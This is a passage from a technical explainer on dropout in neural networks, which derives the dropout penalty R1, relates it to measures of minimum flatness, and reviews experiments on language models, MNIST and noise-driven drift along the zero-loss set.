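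| | Average over six tasks | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.8% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Stronger weight decay | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Dropout | 51.3% | 56.6% | 50.2% |

Dropout raised the average by 4.5 points, but almost half of the total gain came from LAMBADA. On the other five tasks, it was only 0.5 points better than stronger weight decay. The results table has no error bars, so that difference may not be meaningful. A keep probability of 0.7 also worked well, while 0.5 was too low. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved the task scores, so preventing overfitting was not enough to raise them much. Gao and colleagues did not measure flatness.

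Their comparison also included a diffusion language model, which learns to restore randomly hidden words and tends to overfit less on repeated text. It averaged 48.1%, below the ordinary model with dropout. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also report that noise in the inputs or parameters helped ordinary models, but in their tests it could not close the gap to diffusion models.

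Dropout may not be enough when the training text is very limited. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens with a keep probability of 0.9 in every run. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 257 million weights reached a validation loss of 3.88 at its best number of epochs, which was only 8. Much stronger weight decay, along with a new learning rate and number of epochs, lowered the loss to 3.42. Because the keep probability never changed, these results are little help in judging how much dropout contributed. They show that a model can overfit badly with dropout on, and that a gain from dropout over a weakly regularised baseline might shrink once the weight decay is well tuned.

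Whether noise helps may depend on how often the text repeats. In 2019, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first epoch and increasing the drop rate with each repetition. An experiment with a different kind of noise fits this idea. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested BPE-dropout, which randomly changes how words split into tokens but leaves all the network's units on. For models with 45 million weights, it changed the held-out loss as follows, in bits per byte of text:

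| Epochs | Change in loss with BPE-dropout |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Turning the noise off for the last 20% of training worked better than leaving it on in runs of up to 4 epochs, but worse in runs of 16. Ordinary dropout could similarly go from harmful to helpful as the number of epochs increases, since it hurt in the single-epoch experiments and helped over 120 epochs. However, those experiments used different models and data, and a direct test would have to vary the number of epochs and the keep probability together.

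## What does dropout add to the loss that training minimises?

Dropout adds a penalty to the average training loss. The penalty is larger when a few units supply most of the network's output than when many units each supply a little. For squared loss with dropout on the last hidden layer, it has an exact formula, R1, which does not involve the learning rate. In a wide network, the penalty can leave the loss measured with dropout off very close to zero, so the penalty could still affect the weights of a network that already fits its training data.

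### Deriving the penalty

Take a network with one output. On training example i, its prediction is a constant plus the sum of the contributions cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the output of unit j times that unit's output weight. Dropout multiplies each contribution by 1 + ηⱼ. The random number ηⱼ is (1 − p)/p with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which gives the factors 1/p and 0 from the first section. Its average is zero, and the average of its square is

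p × ((1 − p)/p)² + (1 − p) × 1 = (1 − p)/p.

Let eᵢ be the full network's error on example i. Under dropout the error becomes eᵢ + Σⱼ ηⱼcᵢⱼ. Squaring it and averaging over masks gives four kinds of term:

- eᵢ² does not depend on the mask, so it stays.
- 2eᵢ Σⱼ ηⱼcᵢⱼ averages to zero, because each ηⱼ does.
- The products ηⱼηₖcᵢⱼcᵢₖ for two different units also average to zero, because dropout switches units on and off independently of each other.
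- The squares ηⱼ²cᵢⱼ² average to cᵢⱼ² × (1 − p)/p.

Halving the result and averaging over the n training examples gives the ordinary training loss plus

R1 = (1 − p)/(2np) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ².

In the four-unit example from the first section, the contributions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.28. With p = 0.5 and one example, R1 is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The full network fits that example exactly, so R1 accounts for all of the average dropout-on loss of 0.14.

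Zhang and Xu prove the formula for fully connected networks of any depth if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. For networks with several outputs, the formula includes each unit's contributions to all of them. *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) derives this version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit adds the squared length of its outgoing weights, multiplied by the average square of its output.

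The learning rate does not appear in R1. When the learning rate is very small, the weights hardly move over hundreds of steps, so the effects of the individual masks average out. Training then follows the slope of the average dropout-on loss, which includes R1. Minibatch noise leaves no such term behind, because the loss averaged over all minibatches is simply the full training loss. As the learning rate approaches zero, minibatch training therefore approaches full-batch training, while dropout training approaches gradient descent on the data loss plus R1. (The gradient-norm penalty R2, by contrast, shrinks along with the learning rate.)

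R1 also does not depend on the training targets or on how well the network fits them. It is zero only if every unit contributes nothing on every training example. R1 varies within the zero-loss set, where the data loss is constant, so it can distinguish between perfect fits.

Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change its contribution, so it doesn't change R1 either. In the two-weight network from the first section, R1 is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the Hessian traces are very different. Weight decay does distinguish between these points, because it penalises the squared weights. Arora and colleagues point out that a network's weights can be arbitrarily large while its dropout penalty stays small.

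### Why the data loss can still approach zero

A small example shows how the penalty and a near-perfect fit can coexist. Suppose there is one training example with right answer 1, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions c₁ to cₘ of m units. With λ = (1 − p)/p, the average dropout-on loss is

½(c₁ + … + cₘ − 1)² + ½λ(c₁² + … + cₘ²).

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each contribution is zero:

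(c₁ + … + cₘ − 1) + λcⱼ = 0.

The bracket is the same for every unit, so all the contributions must be equal. Replacing their sum with m × c gives c = 1/(m + λ). The prediction is m/(m + λ), a little below the right answer, and the dropout-off loss is ½(λ/(m + λ))². At p = 0.5, λ is 1 and the values are:

| Units | Contribution of each unit | Prediction | Dropout-off loss | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
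| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.056 (1/18) | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.909 | 0.0041 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.000049 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |

Dropout prevents a good fit with two units, but with 1,000 units the fit is almost perfect and R1 is a thousand times larger than the remaining data loss. In general, the ratio of R1 to the data loss at the minimum is m/λ.

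The minimum value of R1 also shrinks in absolute terms as the width m grows, roughly in proportion to 1/m. Arora and colleagues find the same dependence on width in models that multiply two matrices. But the size of this minimum matters less than how much R1 varies between fits. For example, in a perfect fit with 1,000 units, R1 is 0.5 if one unit contributes 1 and the others nothing, and 0.0005 if every unit contributes 0.001. The data loss is zero in both cases, but the average loss with dropout on differs by a factor of 1,000.

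A 2012 paper introduced dropout to prevent "co-adaptation", in which units become useful only in combination with particular other units. Arora and colleagues argue that the penalty does this because it is smaller when units contribute nearly equally than when a small group of them contributes most.

With a real dataset rather than a single example, the units usually can't contribute equally on every image, because a unit that responds strongly to a handwritten 7 may contribute little on a 3. How close the data loss gets to zero then depends on how widely the network can spread the contributions while still telling the examples apart.

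### Other losses and other layers

The derivation above relies on the squared loss and a linear last step. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) had earlier studied dropout on the input features of linear models. For linear regression, it obtained an exact penalty similar to weight decay, except that each squared weight is multiplied by the sum of the squares of its feature over the training data. *Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) describes the relationship between dropout and weight decay as more subtle than this widely cited result suggests.

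For logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of one of two classes, Wager and colleagues approximated the dropout penalty on each example as half the variance that dropout adds to the score, multiplied by the cross-entropy curvature q(1 − q). This curvature is close to zero for confident predictions. Features that are zero on an example add nothing to the penalty there, so a rare feature can have a large weight while adding little to the penalty if it leads to confident predictions.

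They tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where at least one useful feature was active, logistic regression was right 73% of the time with dropout and 66% of the time with a penalty on the squared weights. Over all test examples the gap was smaller, at 55% against 53%.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the approach to deep networks. They define the penalty as the average dropout-on loss minus the dropout-off loss, and call it explicit regularisation because it changes the objective. (Zhang and Xu call the same kind of term implicit.) Suppose that dropout changes the output hⱼ of each unit in some hidden layer to hⱼ + ηⱼhⱼ. Expanding the loss ℓ to second order in these changes gives a term proportional to ηⱼ, which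 averages to zero, and a term proportional to the curvature. The approximate penalty on one example is

(1 − p)/(2p) × Σⱼ hⱼ² × ∂²ℓ/∂hⱼ².

(The factor has the wrong sign in the paper.) For squared loss and the last hidden layer, the second derivative is the square of the output weight, so the formula reduces to R1. If several layers use dropout, their penalties add up because their masks are independent of one another.

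The second derivative has two parts, one from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and one from the curvature of the later layers. Wei and colleagues drop the second part because it can be negative, which would make it unsuitable as a penalty. The part they keep is large when a unit is active, the outputs are sensitive to it, and the loss is sensitive to those outputs.

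With cross-entropy, the last of these factors depends on the predicted probabilities. If the network gives class k the probability qₖ (pₖ in the paper), the curvature of the loss with respect to that class's score is qₖ(1 − qₖ). The penalty therefore gives the most weight to classes with intermediate probabilities. In a language model, where each word is a class, most words have a probability close to zero and add little to the penalty.

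Wei and colleagues tested whether this weighting matters by training an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, with their penalty in place of dropout. They trained it on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 900,000 words, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, on held-out text. The weighting made a large difference in this case. Perplexity was 84.5 with their penalty but 108.8 when they weighted all outputs equally, even after they tuned the penalty's strength. That was barely better than the 112.0 they got from a penalty on the network's squared weights.

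The expansion assumes that dropout changes the network's scores only slightly, which may not be true. Wager and colleagues found that the approximation tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions. For example, suppose two units each contribute 5 to the margin between the right class and a single wrong one, and p = 0.5. The full network has a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.000045. One mask in four turns both units off, which makes the margin zero and the loss 0.69. The true penalty is therefore about 0.17, but the approximation gives 0.0011, about 150 times too small. With 1,000 units contributing 0.01 each, the margin is rarely far from 10, and the true penalty and the approximation are both about 0.0000023.

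Wei and colleagues similarly argue that the expansion can work in wide layers because independent changes to many units partly cancel in the next layer. In an LSTM trained with half of its hidden units switched off at each step, the average penalty on the training data was 0.053, and their approximation accounted for just over 80% of it. This is good agreement for so large a perturbation, but it is averaged over one model's whole training set. The two-unit example suggests that the error could be much larger on the examples a network fits most confidently. R1 for squared loss has no such error, so it is easier to test.

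### Replacing dropout with R1

Zhang and Xu tested whether R1 alone could reproduce the effect of dropout. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the first 1,000 images of MNIST, using full-batch gradient descent. One set used dropout on the hidden layer, and the other instead had R1 added to the loss, with its strength determined by the keep probability. The learning rate was 0.005, small enough that R2 should have had little influence.

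| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Data loss with dropout | Over 88% |
| Data loss plus R1, without dropout | Over 88% |
| Data loss alone | 79% |

The two methods gave similar accuracies at each keep probability, and their final values of the data loss and of R1 were almost indistinguishable. The match in data loss and R1 matters because two networks can have the same test accuracy for quite different reasons. Here, the networks trained with R1 had the same balance between fitting the data and keeping contributions small as those trained with dropout.

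This is strong evidence that the formula describes dropout well in this setting, but weaker evidence about dropout in general, because R1 leaves out some effects of random masks and a small learning rate suppresses those effects. Wei and colleagues' penalty alone did not match ordinary dropout on Penn Treebank, so noise in the updates may matter in other settings.

### Was the 79% baseline fully trained?

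The gap of at least nine points between the data loss alone and the other two methods is much larger than the 0.6-point gap that Zhang and Xu found for a digit classifier trained on all of MNIST. This is probably partly because a network can overfit 1,000 images more easily than 60,000. But the baseline also looks weak. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015), a fully connected network trained on 1,000 labelled MNIST images had a test error of 5.7% (94.3% accuracy). That network used random noise and batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs to each layer and can reduce overfitting, so a network without them might not reach the same accuracy.

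The baseline may be weak because training stopped too early. Zhang and Xu do not give the number of steps or the final training loss. At a learning rate of 0.005, gradient descent near a minimum needs about 200 steps to reduce the error by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in a direction where the curvature is 1, and about 20,000 steps where the curvature is 0.01. The network could have learned the main differences between digits while its weights had barely moved in low-curvature directions. However, the dropout networks used the same learning rate, so slow training should have held them back too. Stopping early would explain the gap only if the penalty sped up the learning of useful features.

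Large starting weights are another possibility. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images, using squared loss. Training and test error were both low with standard starting weights, but when the starting weights were enlarged, the network fit the training images quickly and its test accuracy improved only much later. They suggest that a network with large weights can reach a nearby solution that fits the data but generalises badly, where the gradient is almost zero, so it stays there unless something such as weight decay reduces the weights.

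R1 could have a similar effect in Zhang and Xu's experiment. Large random starting weights produce large random contributions from the hidden units, which can cancel on the training images but not on new ones. Since R1 penalises each contribution separately, it would reduce them even where they cancel. Zhang and Xu do not state the starting weights for the MNIST test, but in several of their curve-fitting experiments they drew them from a distribution with variance 1/m^0.2. For 1,000 hidden units, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is more than 20 times PyTorch's default for the output weights. If they did something similar for MNIST, the 79% would partly reflect unusually large starting weights, and dropout would help less with standard ones.

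The baseline could reach 100% training accuracy without having converged. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's experiment without weight decay and for much longer. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy was still low then, peaked at about a million steps, and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy remained perfect. The measured benefit of dropout over such a baseline would depend heavily on when training stopped.

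A better baseline would use standard starting weights and train until both the training loss and the test accuracy stopped changing. This would probably reduce the nine-point gap, though it is unclear by how much. The match between dropout and R1 does not depend on the baseline. But if all the runs stopped early, the match would apply only to the part of training before the data loss gets close to zero.

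## Why would that added penalty lead to flatter minima?

Lowering R1 shrinks the weights, and in a network with one hidden layer, smaller weights make the training loss less curved. Zhang and Xu prove that whenever training starts from a perfect fit, R1 initially lowers the Hessian trace. But the proof covers only the first instant, when the weights also begin to move away from the perfect fit. Once the data loss has restored the fit, the trace can be lower than before, unchanged or higher. R1 always measures a different kind of curvature, which is how much the loss rises when the outputs of the hidden units change.

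### The theorem and its proof

Zhang and Xu's Theorem 2 is about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, trained with squared loss and dropout on the hidden layer. Unit j has input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. Its output on training example i is hᵢⱼ, so its contribution cᵢⱼ is aⱼhᵢⱼ. In this notation, with λ = (1 − p)/p as before, the penalty is

R1 = λ/(2n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aⱼ²hᵢⱼ².

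According to the theorem, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the data loss plus R1 lowers the Hessian trace at any moment when the data loss is exactly zero and the gradient of R1 is nonzero.

As noted earlier, the trace at a perfect fit is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The slope of the output is hᵢⱼ for the output weight aⱼ, and aⱼxᵢ for the input weights wⱼ if the unit is active on example i. The trace is therefore

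T = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ² + aⱼ²|xᵢ|²),

where the second term counts only when unit j is active on example i. (In this kind of network the formula also holds away from a perfect fit, except at the kinks of the ReLUs, because the output is a straight-line function of any single weight.)

Under gradient flow, T changes at a rate of minus the inner product of two gradients, that of T and that of the training objective. To compute an inner product, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The data loss has no gradient at a perfect fit, so only R1 matters:

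| | Gradient of R1 | Gradient of T |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight aⱼ | (λ/n) × aⱼ × Qⱼ | (2/n) × aⱼ × Xⱼ |
| Input weights wⱼ | (λ/n) × aⱼ² × vⱼ | (2/n) × vⱼ |

Here Qⱼ is the sum of hᵢⱼ² over the training examples, Xⱼ is the sum of |xᵢ|² over the examples on which the unit is active, and vⱼ is the sum of hᵢⱼxᵢ. In each row, the two gradients point the same way. Their inner product is

(2λ/n²) × Σⱼ aⱼ² × (QⱼXⱼ + |vⱼ|²).

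No term can be negative. If the gradient of R1 is not zero, at least one unit has a non-zero output weight and is active on some example, so at least one term is positive and the trace falls. (Zhang and Xu's version of the proof loses a factor of 2 in the gradient of R1, which does not affect the sign.)

### After the first instant

The theorem's condition on R1 is that its gradient is not zero. Every perfect fit meets this condition if at least one right answer is nonzero, because some unit must then contribute to the output. The theorem therefore applies even to the perfect fit with the smallest R1. The trace still starts to fall there, because the network can lower both R1 and the trace by shrinking its weights and fitting the data a little less well.

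So we cannot infer from the initial fall in the trace whether R1 leads to a flatter perfect fit. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, describe what happens next when the penalty is weak. If a step along the slope of R1 takes the weights off the zero-loss set, the gradient of the data loss becomes nonzero and pushes them back. It is much stronger than the gradient of R1, so it cancels the part of the movement that spoils the fit and leaves only the movement along the set. The return to the set also changes the trace, and Theorem 2 does not cover that change.

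### Two units and one training example

A small calculation, which is not in Zhang and Xu's paper, shows how much the return can matter. It uses two active units and one training example with input 1 and right answer 1. The contributions are c₁ = a₁w₁ and c₂ = a₂w₂, and a perfect fit needs c₁ + c₂ = 1. The penalty is ½λ(c₁² + c₂²), and the trace is a₁² + w₁² + a₂² + w₂². The keep probability is close to 1, so the penalty is weak and the weights stay very near a perfect fit.

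The trace depends on the separate weights, while the data loss and R1 depend only on the contributions. Three steps connect them:

- Let gⱼ be the slope of the data loss plus R1 with respect to cⱼ. By the chain rule, aⱼ changes at the rate −gⱼwⱼ and wⱼ at the rate −gⱼaⱼ.
- It follows that aⱼ² and wⱼ² both change at the rate −2gⱼcⱼ. Their difference, dⱼ = aⱼ² − wⱼ², stays constant throughout training.
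- Since (aⱼ² + wⱼ²)² = (aⱼ² − wⱼ²)² + 4aⱼ²wⱼ², each unit's share of the trace is sⱼ = √(dⱼ² + 4cⱼ²).

Among perfect fits, R1 is smaller the closer c₁ and c₂ are to each other, so gradient flow brings them together. The effect on the trace depends on where the weights start:

| d₁ and d₂ | Contributions (c₁, c₂) | c₁² + c₂² | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1.5, −0.5) → (1, 0) | 2.5 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
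| 0 and 0 | (0.9, 0.1) → (0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 → 0.5 | 2 → 2 |
| 0 and 3 | (0.1, 0.9) → (0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 → 0.5 | 3.70 → 4.16 |

R1 falls in every row. When d₁ and d₂ are both zero, each unit is balanced (its two weights are equally large) and the trace is 2(|c₁| + |c₂|). When the contributions start at (1.5, −0.5), the units partly cancel each other, and removing the cancellation halves the trace. The contributions approach (1, 0) and go no further, because both weights of the second unit shrink to zero along with its contribution. When the contributions start at (0.9, 0.1), there is nothing to cancel, so the sum of their absolute values stays at 1 and the trace does not change.

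In the last row, the second unit starts with a much larger output weight (about 1.80) than input weight (about 0.50). Its share of the trace can't fall below 3, however little it contributes. As its contribution drops from 0.9 to 0.5, its share falls only from 3.50 to 3.16, while the balanced unit's share rises from 0.20 to 1. The trace would be lowest if the unbalanced unit made the whole contribution, but R1 is lowest when the two units contribute equally.

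All three starting points agree with Theorem 2. By the formula in the proof, R1 on its own changes the trace at the rate −4λ(c₁² + c₂²). It also lowers the prediction, at the rate λ(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂). To hold the prediction near 1, the data loss must raise it equally fast, which adds 4λ(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂)/(s₁ + s₂) to the rate of change of the trace. At the start, the rates in multiples of λ are:

| Starting point | Due to R1 | Due to the data loss | Total |
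|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5), both balanced | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| (0.9, 0.1), both balanced | −3.28 | +3.28 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9), with d = 0 and 3 | −3.28 | +3.43 | +0.15 |

The theorem fixes the sign of the column for R1, but the change in flatness along the zero-loss set is the total.

### Would the trace fall in a real network?

The two-unit example suggests R1 lowers the trace most when many contributions cancel. Suppose 1,000 balanced units fit the same training example, with 505 contributing 0.1 each and 495 contributing −0.1 each. The trace is 200. Gradient flow with a weak penalty gradually removes the negative contributions and spreads the rest evenly, which lowers the trace to about 2. Large random starting weights produce this kind of cancellation. Several of Zhang and Xu's curve-fitting experiments start with such weights, so a big drop in the trace would be unsurprising in those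 experiments.

Real units are not usually balanced, though. In a larger network, the sum of a unit's squared output weights minus the sum of its squared input weights, including the bias, stays constant under gradient flow on the data loss plus R1. In a network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, PyTorch's default starting weights give each hidden unit squared input weights that add up to about 1/3 and squared output weights that add up to about 1/300. Weight decay can remove this difference because it shrinks large weights faster than small ones.

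Ordinary training also reduces the difference slightly, because its steps are not infinitely small. In the two-unit network, a step with learning rate ε multiplies dⱼ by 1 − ε²gⱼ², where gⱼ is now the slope under that step's dropout mask. This slowly balances the units and lowers the trace, but it results from the step size, not from R1. With p = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and the unbalanced weights from the table, the difference would take about 2,000 steps to halve near (0.5, 0.5), whereas the gap between the contributions would halve in about 40.

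This counterexample disproves the general claim that a lower R1 always means a lower trace along the zero-loss set. It doesn't show how often R1 raises the trace in practice, because with many training examples the trace also depends on which examples activate each unit and on the size of the inputs.

### Curvature in activations and in weights

R1 and the trace can move in opposite directions because R1 measures how the loss responds to changes in the units' outputs (their activations), while the trace measures how it responds to changes in the weights. In the two-unit network, dropout changes unit j's output by a relative amount ηⱼ, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to ηⱼ is cⱼ² = aⱼ²wⱼ². R1 is λ/2 times the sum of these derivatives over both units. The Hessian trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the weights, which are wⱼ² for aⱼ and aⱼ² for wⱼ. So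 R1 depends on the product of each unit's squared weights and the trace depends on their sum, which is why rescaling a unit changes the trace but not R1.

Wei and colleagues draw the same distinction for deep networks, between the curvature with respect to hidden layers in their penalty and the curvature with respect to weights in the usual measures of flatness. They call the two closely related, because the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the weight's input activation multiplied by the slope with respect to the sum that the weight feeds into. But the two can still differ. If a unit has a small activation and a large output weight, the loss is very sensitive to a change of fixed size in the activation, but much less sensitive to a 10% change. Dropout changes activations in proportion to their size, as in the second case.

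Shalova and colleagues compare dropout with label noise, which adds random errors to the correct answers during training. For small learning rates, label noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set towards a lower Hessian trace. Their example is a linear model in which each coefficient is u² − v², where u and v are the trainable weights. On the zero-loss set, the dropout penalty for one coefficient is proportional to (u² − v²)², and the label-noise penalty to u² + v². If u² = 1 and v² = 0, the coefficient and both expressions are 1. If u² = 11 and v² = 10, the coefficient and the dropout expression are still 1, but the label-noise expression is 21. Label noise would therefore push the weights towards smaller values here, while the dropout penalty would be the same for both settings.

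### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define a measure of flatness that is much closer to R1 than the trace is. It starts from an identity. Let φ be the list of a layer's activations, w the weights that act on them, and A any square matrix. Then

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so changing the activations by Aφ has the same effect on the predictions as changing the weights by wA. Dropout is the case where A has the random numbers ηⱼ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and R1 is the resulting average rise in the loss. Petzka and colleagues instead let A be a random rotation or reflection, multiplied by a small number δ. This moves the activations in a random direction by a fraction δ of their overall length. At a minimum, the loss rises on average by about δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of units in the layer and κ is the relative flatness.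 For a single output,

κ = (sum of the squared output weights) × (Hessian trace for the output weights).

Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. For several outputs, the definition adds up similar products for every pair of outputs.

Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of another layer by the same number does not change κ. But rescaling a single unit whose output weight belongs to the measured layer can change it. In the two-unit network, κ is (a₁² + a₂²)(w₁² + w₂²). At contributions of (0.5, 0.5), κ is 1 if both units are balanced and 2.08 if one unit has d = 0 and the other d = 3, although both networks compute the same function. On the path from (0.1, 0.9) with these unbalanced units, κ rises from 1.17 to 2.08, so both κ and the trace get worse.

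The same numbers apply to the loss profiles. If each layer counts as one filter, as in Zhang and Xu's fully connected networks, the average curvature along a normalised random direction is exactly κ in the two-unit network. A lower R1 therefore does not guarantee a flatter profile either, and R1 alone does not fully explain the profiles Zhang and Xu measured.

Petzka and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on rescaling with a preprocessing step. They divide each unit's activation by its spread over the training data and multiply its output weights by the same number. (They call this number the variance, but the result holds only for the standard deviation, its square root.) A slightly different normalisation makes the connection with dropout exact. Scale every active unit so that its squared activation averages 1 over the training data. Each output weight's second derivative is then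 1, their sum is m, and the squared output weights add up to the average of Σⱼcᵢⱼ² over the training examples. For squared loss and one output, this gives

κ = 2mp/(1 − p) × R1.

A lower R1 always means a flatter minimum by this version of relative flatness, but only sometimes by the Hessian trace. On the path where the trace rises from 3.70 to 4.16, the normalised κ falls from 1.64 to 1.

Shalova and colleagues point out a similar connection for DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of units. If the on-off masks are replaced with normally distributed noise, the penalty on the zero-loss set multiplies each squared weight by the squared slope of the output with respect to that weight. They describe this as a "diagonal" form of relative flatness. The full form also multiplies squared weights by the slopes for other weights. They add that neither form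 changes when individual weights are rescaled, but the two-unit example shows that this is true only of the diagonal form.

Petzka and colleagues also show when relative flatness should matter for new data. The rise in loss under small changes to the activations approximates the gap between test and training loss if two conditions hold. The right answer must stay the same under these changes, and the training examples, spread out by such changes, must resemble the real data distribution. They tested the first condition on artificial two-class data, using 100 random datasets of 500 examples for each degree of separation between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and this gap grew as the classes moved further apart, and it disappeared when nearby points often had different labels.

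On CIFAR-10, they compared 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than did the Hessian trace, the length of the weights and two other measures. They varied settings such as the starting weights, learning rate, batch size and optimiser to produce the minima, but do not list dropout among these settings. The experiment therefore supports the measure that R1 lowers, but does not test whether dropout improves accuracy by lowering it.

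## What moves the weights once the training loss is close to zero?

Dropout keeps moving the weights after a network fits its training data, because the network still makes errors when some of its units are off. Averaged over many masks, these errors slowly push the weights along the zero-loss set towards fits with a smaller R1. Shalova and colleagues prove this drift occurs for small learning rates and low drop rates. Plain gradient descent stops at the first exact fit it reaches. In an experiment by Zhang and Xu, dropout moved a trained network from one near-perfect fit to another.

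### Why plain gradient descent stops

With squared loss, each training example's contribution to the gradient is its error times the slope of the network's output with respect to the weights. When the network fits the training data exactly, every error is zero, so the step is zero everywhere on the zero-loss set. This also holds for minibatch training, because every example in a minibatch has zero error.

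Dropout keeps moving the weights because dropping units causes errors even when the full network makes almost none. In the four-unit example from the first section, the full network fits its training example exactly, but one mask made the prediction too high by 0.2, and the resulting step lowered two of the weights. Other masks make the prediction too low, so the steps largely cancel, and the part that remains is the gradient of R1.

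Plain gradient descent can also keep moving the weights after training looks finished, because a loss close to zero is not an exact fit. In Prakash and Martin's experiment, which used no weight decay, test accuracy kept changing for millions of steps after training accuracy levelled off.

### A fast phase and a slow one

Shalova and colleagues treat dropout as one case of gradient descent with injected noise. In this section α is the learning rate, and σ² is the variance of the random numbers ηⱼ that perturb the units. For dropout, σ² = (1 − p)/p, which earlier sections called λ. Let L(w, η) be the loss at weights w under noise η, so that L(w, 0) is the ordinary training loss. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion in η gives the average gradient. As in the derivation of R1, the terms proportional to a single ηⱼ or to the product of two different ones average to zero. This leaves the gradient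 of L(w, 0) and a second-order term proportional to σ². The average step is therefore

−α × ∇L(w, 0) − ασ² × ∇Reg(w),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights and Reg is half the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each ηⱼ, taken at η = 0. For a network with one hidden layer, σ² × Reg is R1. (Shalova and colleagues leave the ½ out of the squared loss, which makes their version twice as large.)

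Far from the zero-loss set, the first term is much larger than the second, and the weights approach the set in a number of steps proportional to 1/α. Close to the set, the first term shrinks and the second becomes important. The second term is smaller by a factor of σ², so the weights need about 1/(ασ²) steps to move a noticeable distance along the set.

Shalova and colleagues show both phases in a simulation with two weights. The zero-loss set is a circle, and the loss rises more steeply around some parts of it than others. They add the noise directly to the weights, so Reg is half the Hessian trace. Gradient descent without noise stops where it first meets the circle, but with noise it continues around the circle to a point where the loss rises less steeply. They used α = 0.3 and σ = 0.03, so the two time scales are about 3 and 3,700 steps.

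### Staying on the set

The data loss cancels any part of the regulariser's push that would spoil the fit, leaving only movement along the set. Shalova and colleagues prove that, as α and σ both approach zero, the weights follow gradient flow on Reg projected onto the set, which means they move along the set in the direction that lowers Reg fastest.

For example, suppose that only the output weights of the four-unit network can change, and that its hidden units' outputs stay at 1, 2, 1 and 2. The target output is 1. The table gives each weight's rate of change at the start of the slow phase, in multiples of σ².

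| Unit's output | Starting weight | Change due to R1 | Change due to the data loss | Total | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.40 | +0.44 | +0.04 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.40 | +0.22 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.40 | +0.44 | +0.04 | 0.125 |

R1 on its own would shrink all four weights and lower the prediction. The data loss raises them again, in proportion to the units' outputs, by just enough to hold the prediction steady. Together, R1 and the data loss reduce the third unit's contribution and increase the others' until each contributes 0.25.

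With α = 0.01 and a drop rate of 10%, an error in the prediction shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in about 10 steps, while the slowest part of the shift between units takes about 900 steps to shrink as much. During the drift, the prediction settles about 0.02 below the right answer, because the data loss can counteract R1 only when there is a small error.

### Dropout, label noise and minibatch noise

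Different kinds of noise move the weights at very different speeds. With squared loss, label noise, which adds random errors to the correct answers, only adds a constant to the average loss, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The second term in the average step is therefore zero, so label noise can move the weights only through its random fluctuations.

Random fluctuations accumulate slowly. Each step has a random part of size roughly ασ, and k such steps in random directions add up to about ασ√k, so an effect of fixed size takes about 1/(α²σ²) steps to build up. Dropout also causes fluctuations, but its average push, or drift, produces an effect of that size in fewer steps. With a 10% drop rate (σ = ⅓) and α = 0.01, the fluctuations add up to about 0.01 × ⅓ × √900 = 0.1 after 900 steps, while the drift is of order 1.

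The table compares the time scales for α = 0.01, with label noise set to the same variance as dropout. The values are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the actual times also depend on how steep the loss and the regulariser are.

| Drop rate | σ² | Approach to the set, 1/α | Drift with dropout, 1/(ασ²) | Drift with label noise, 1/(α²σ²) |
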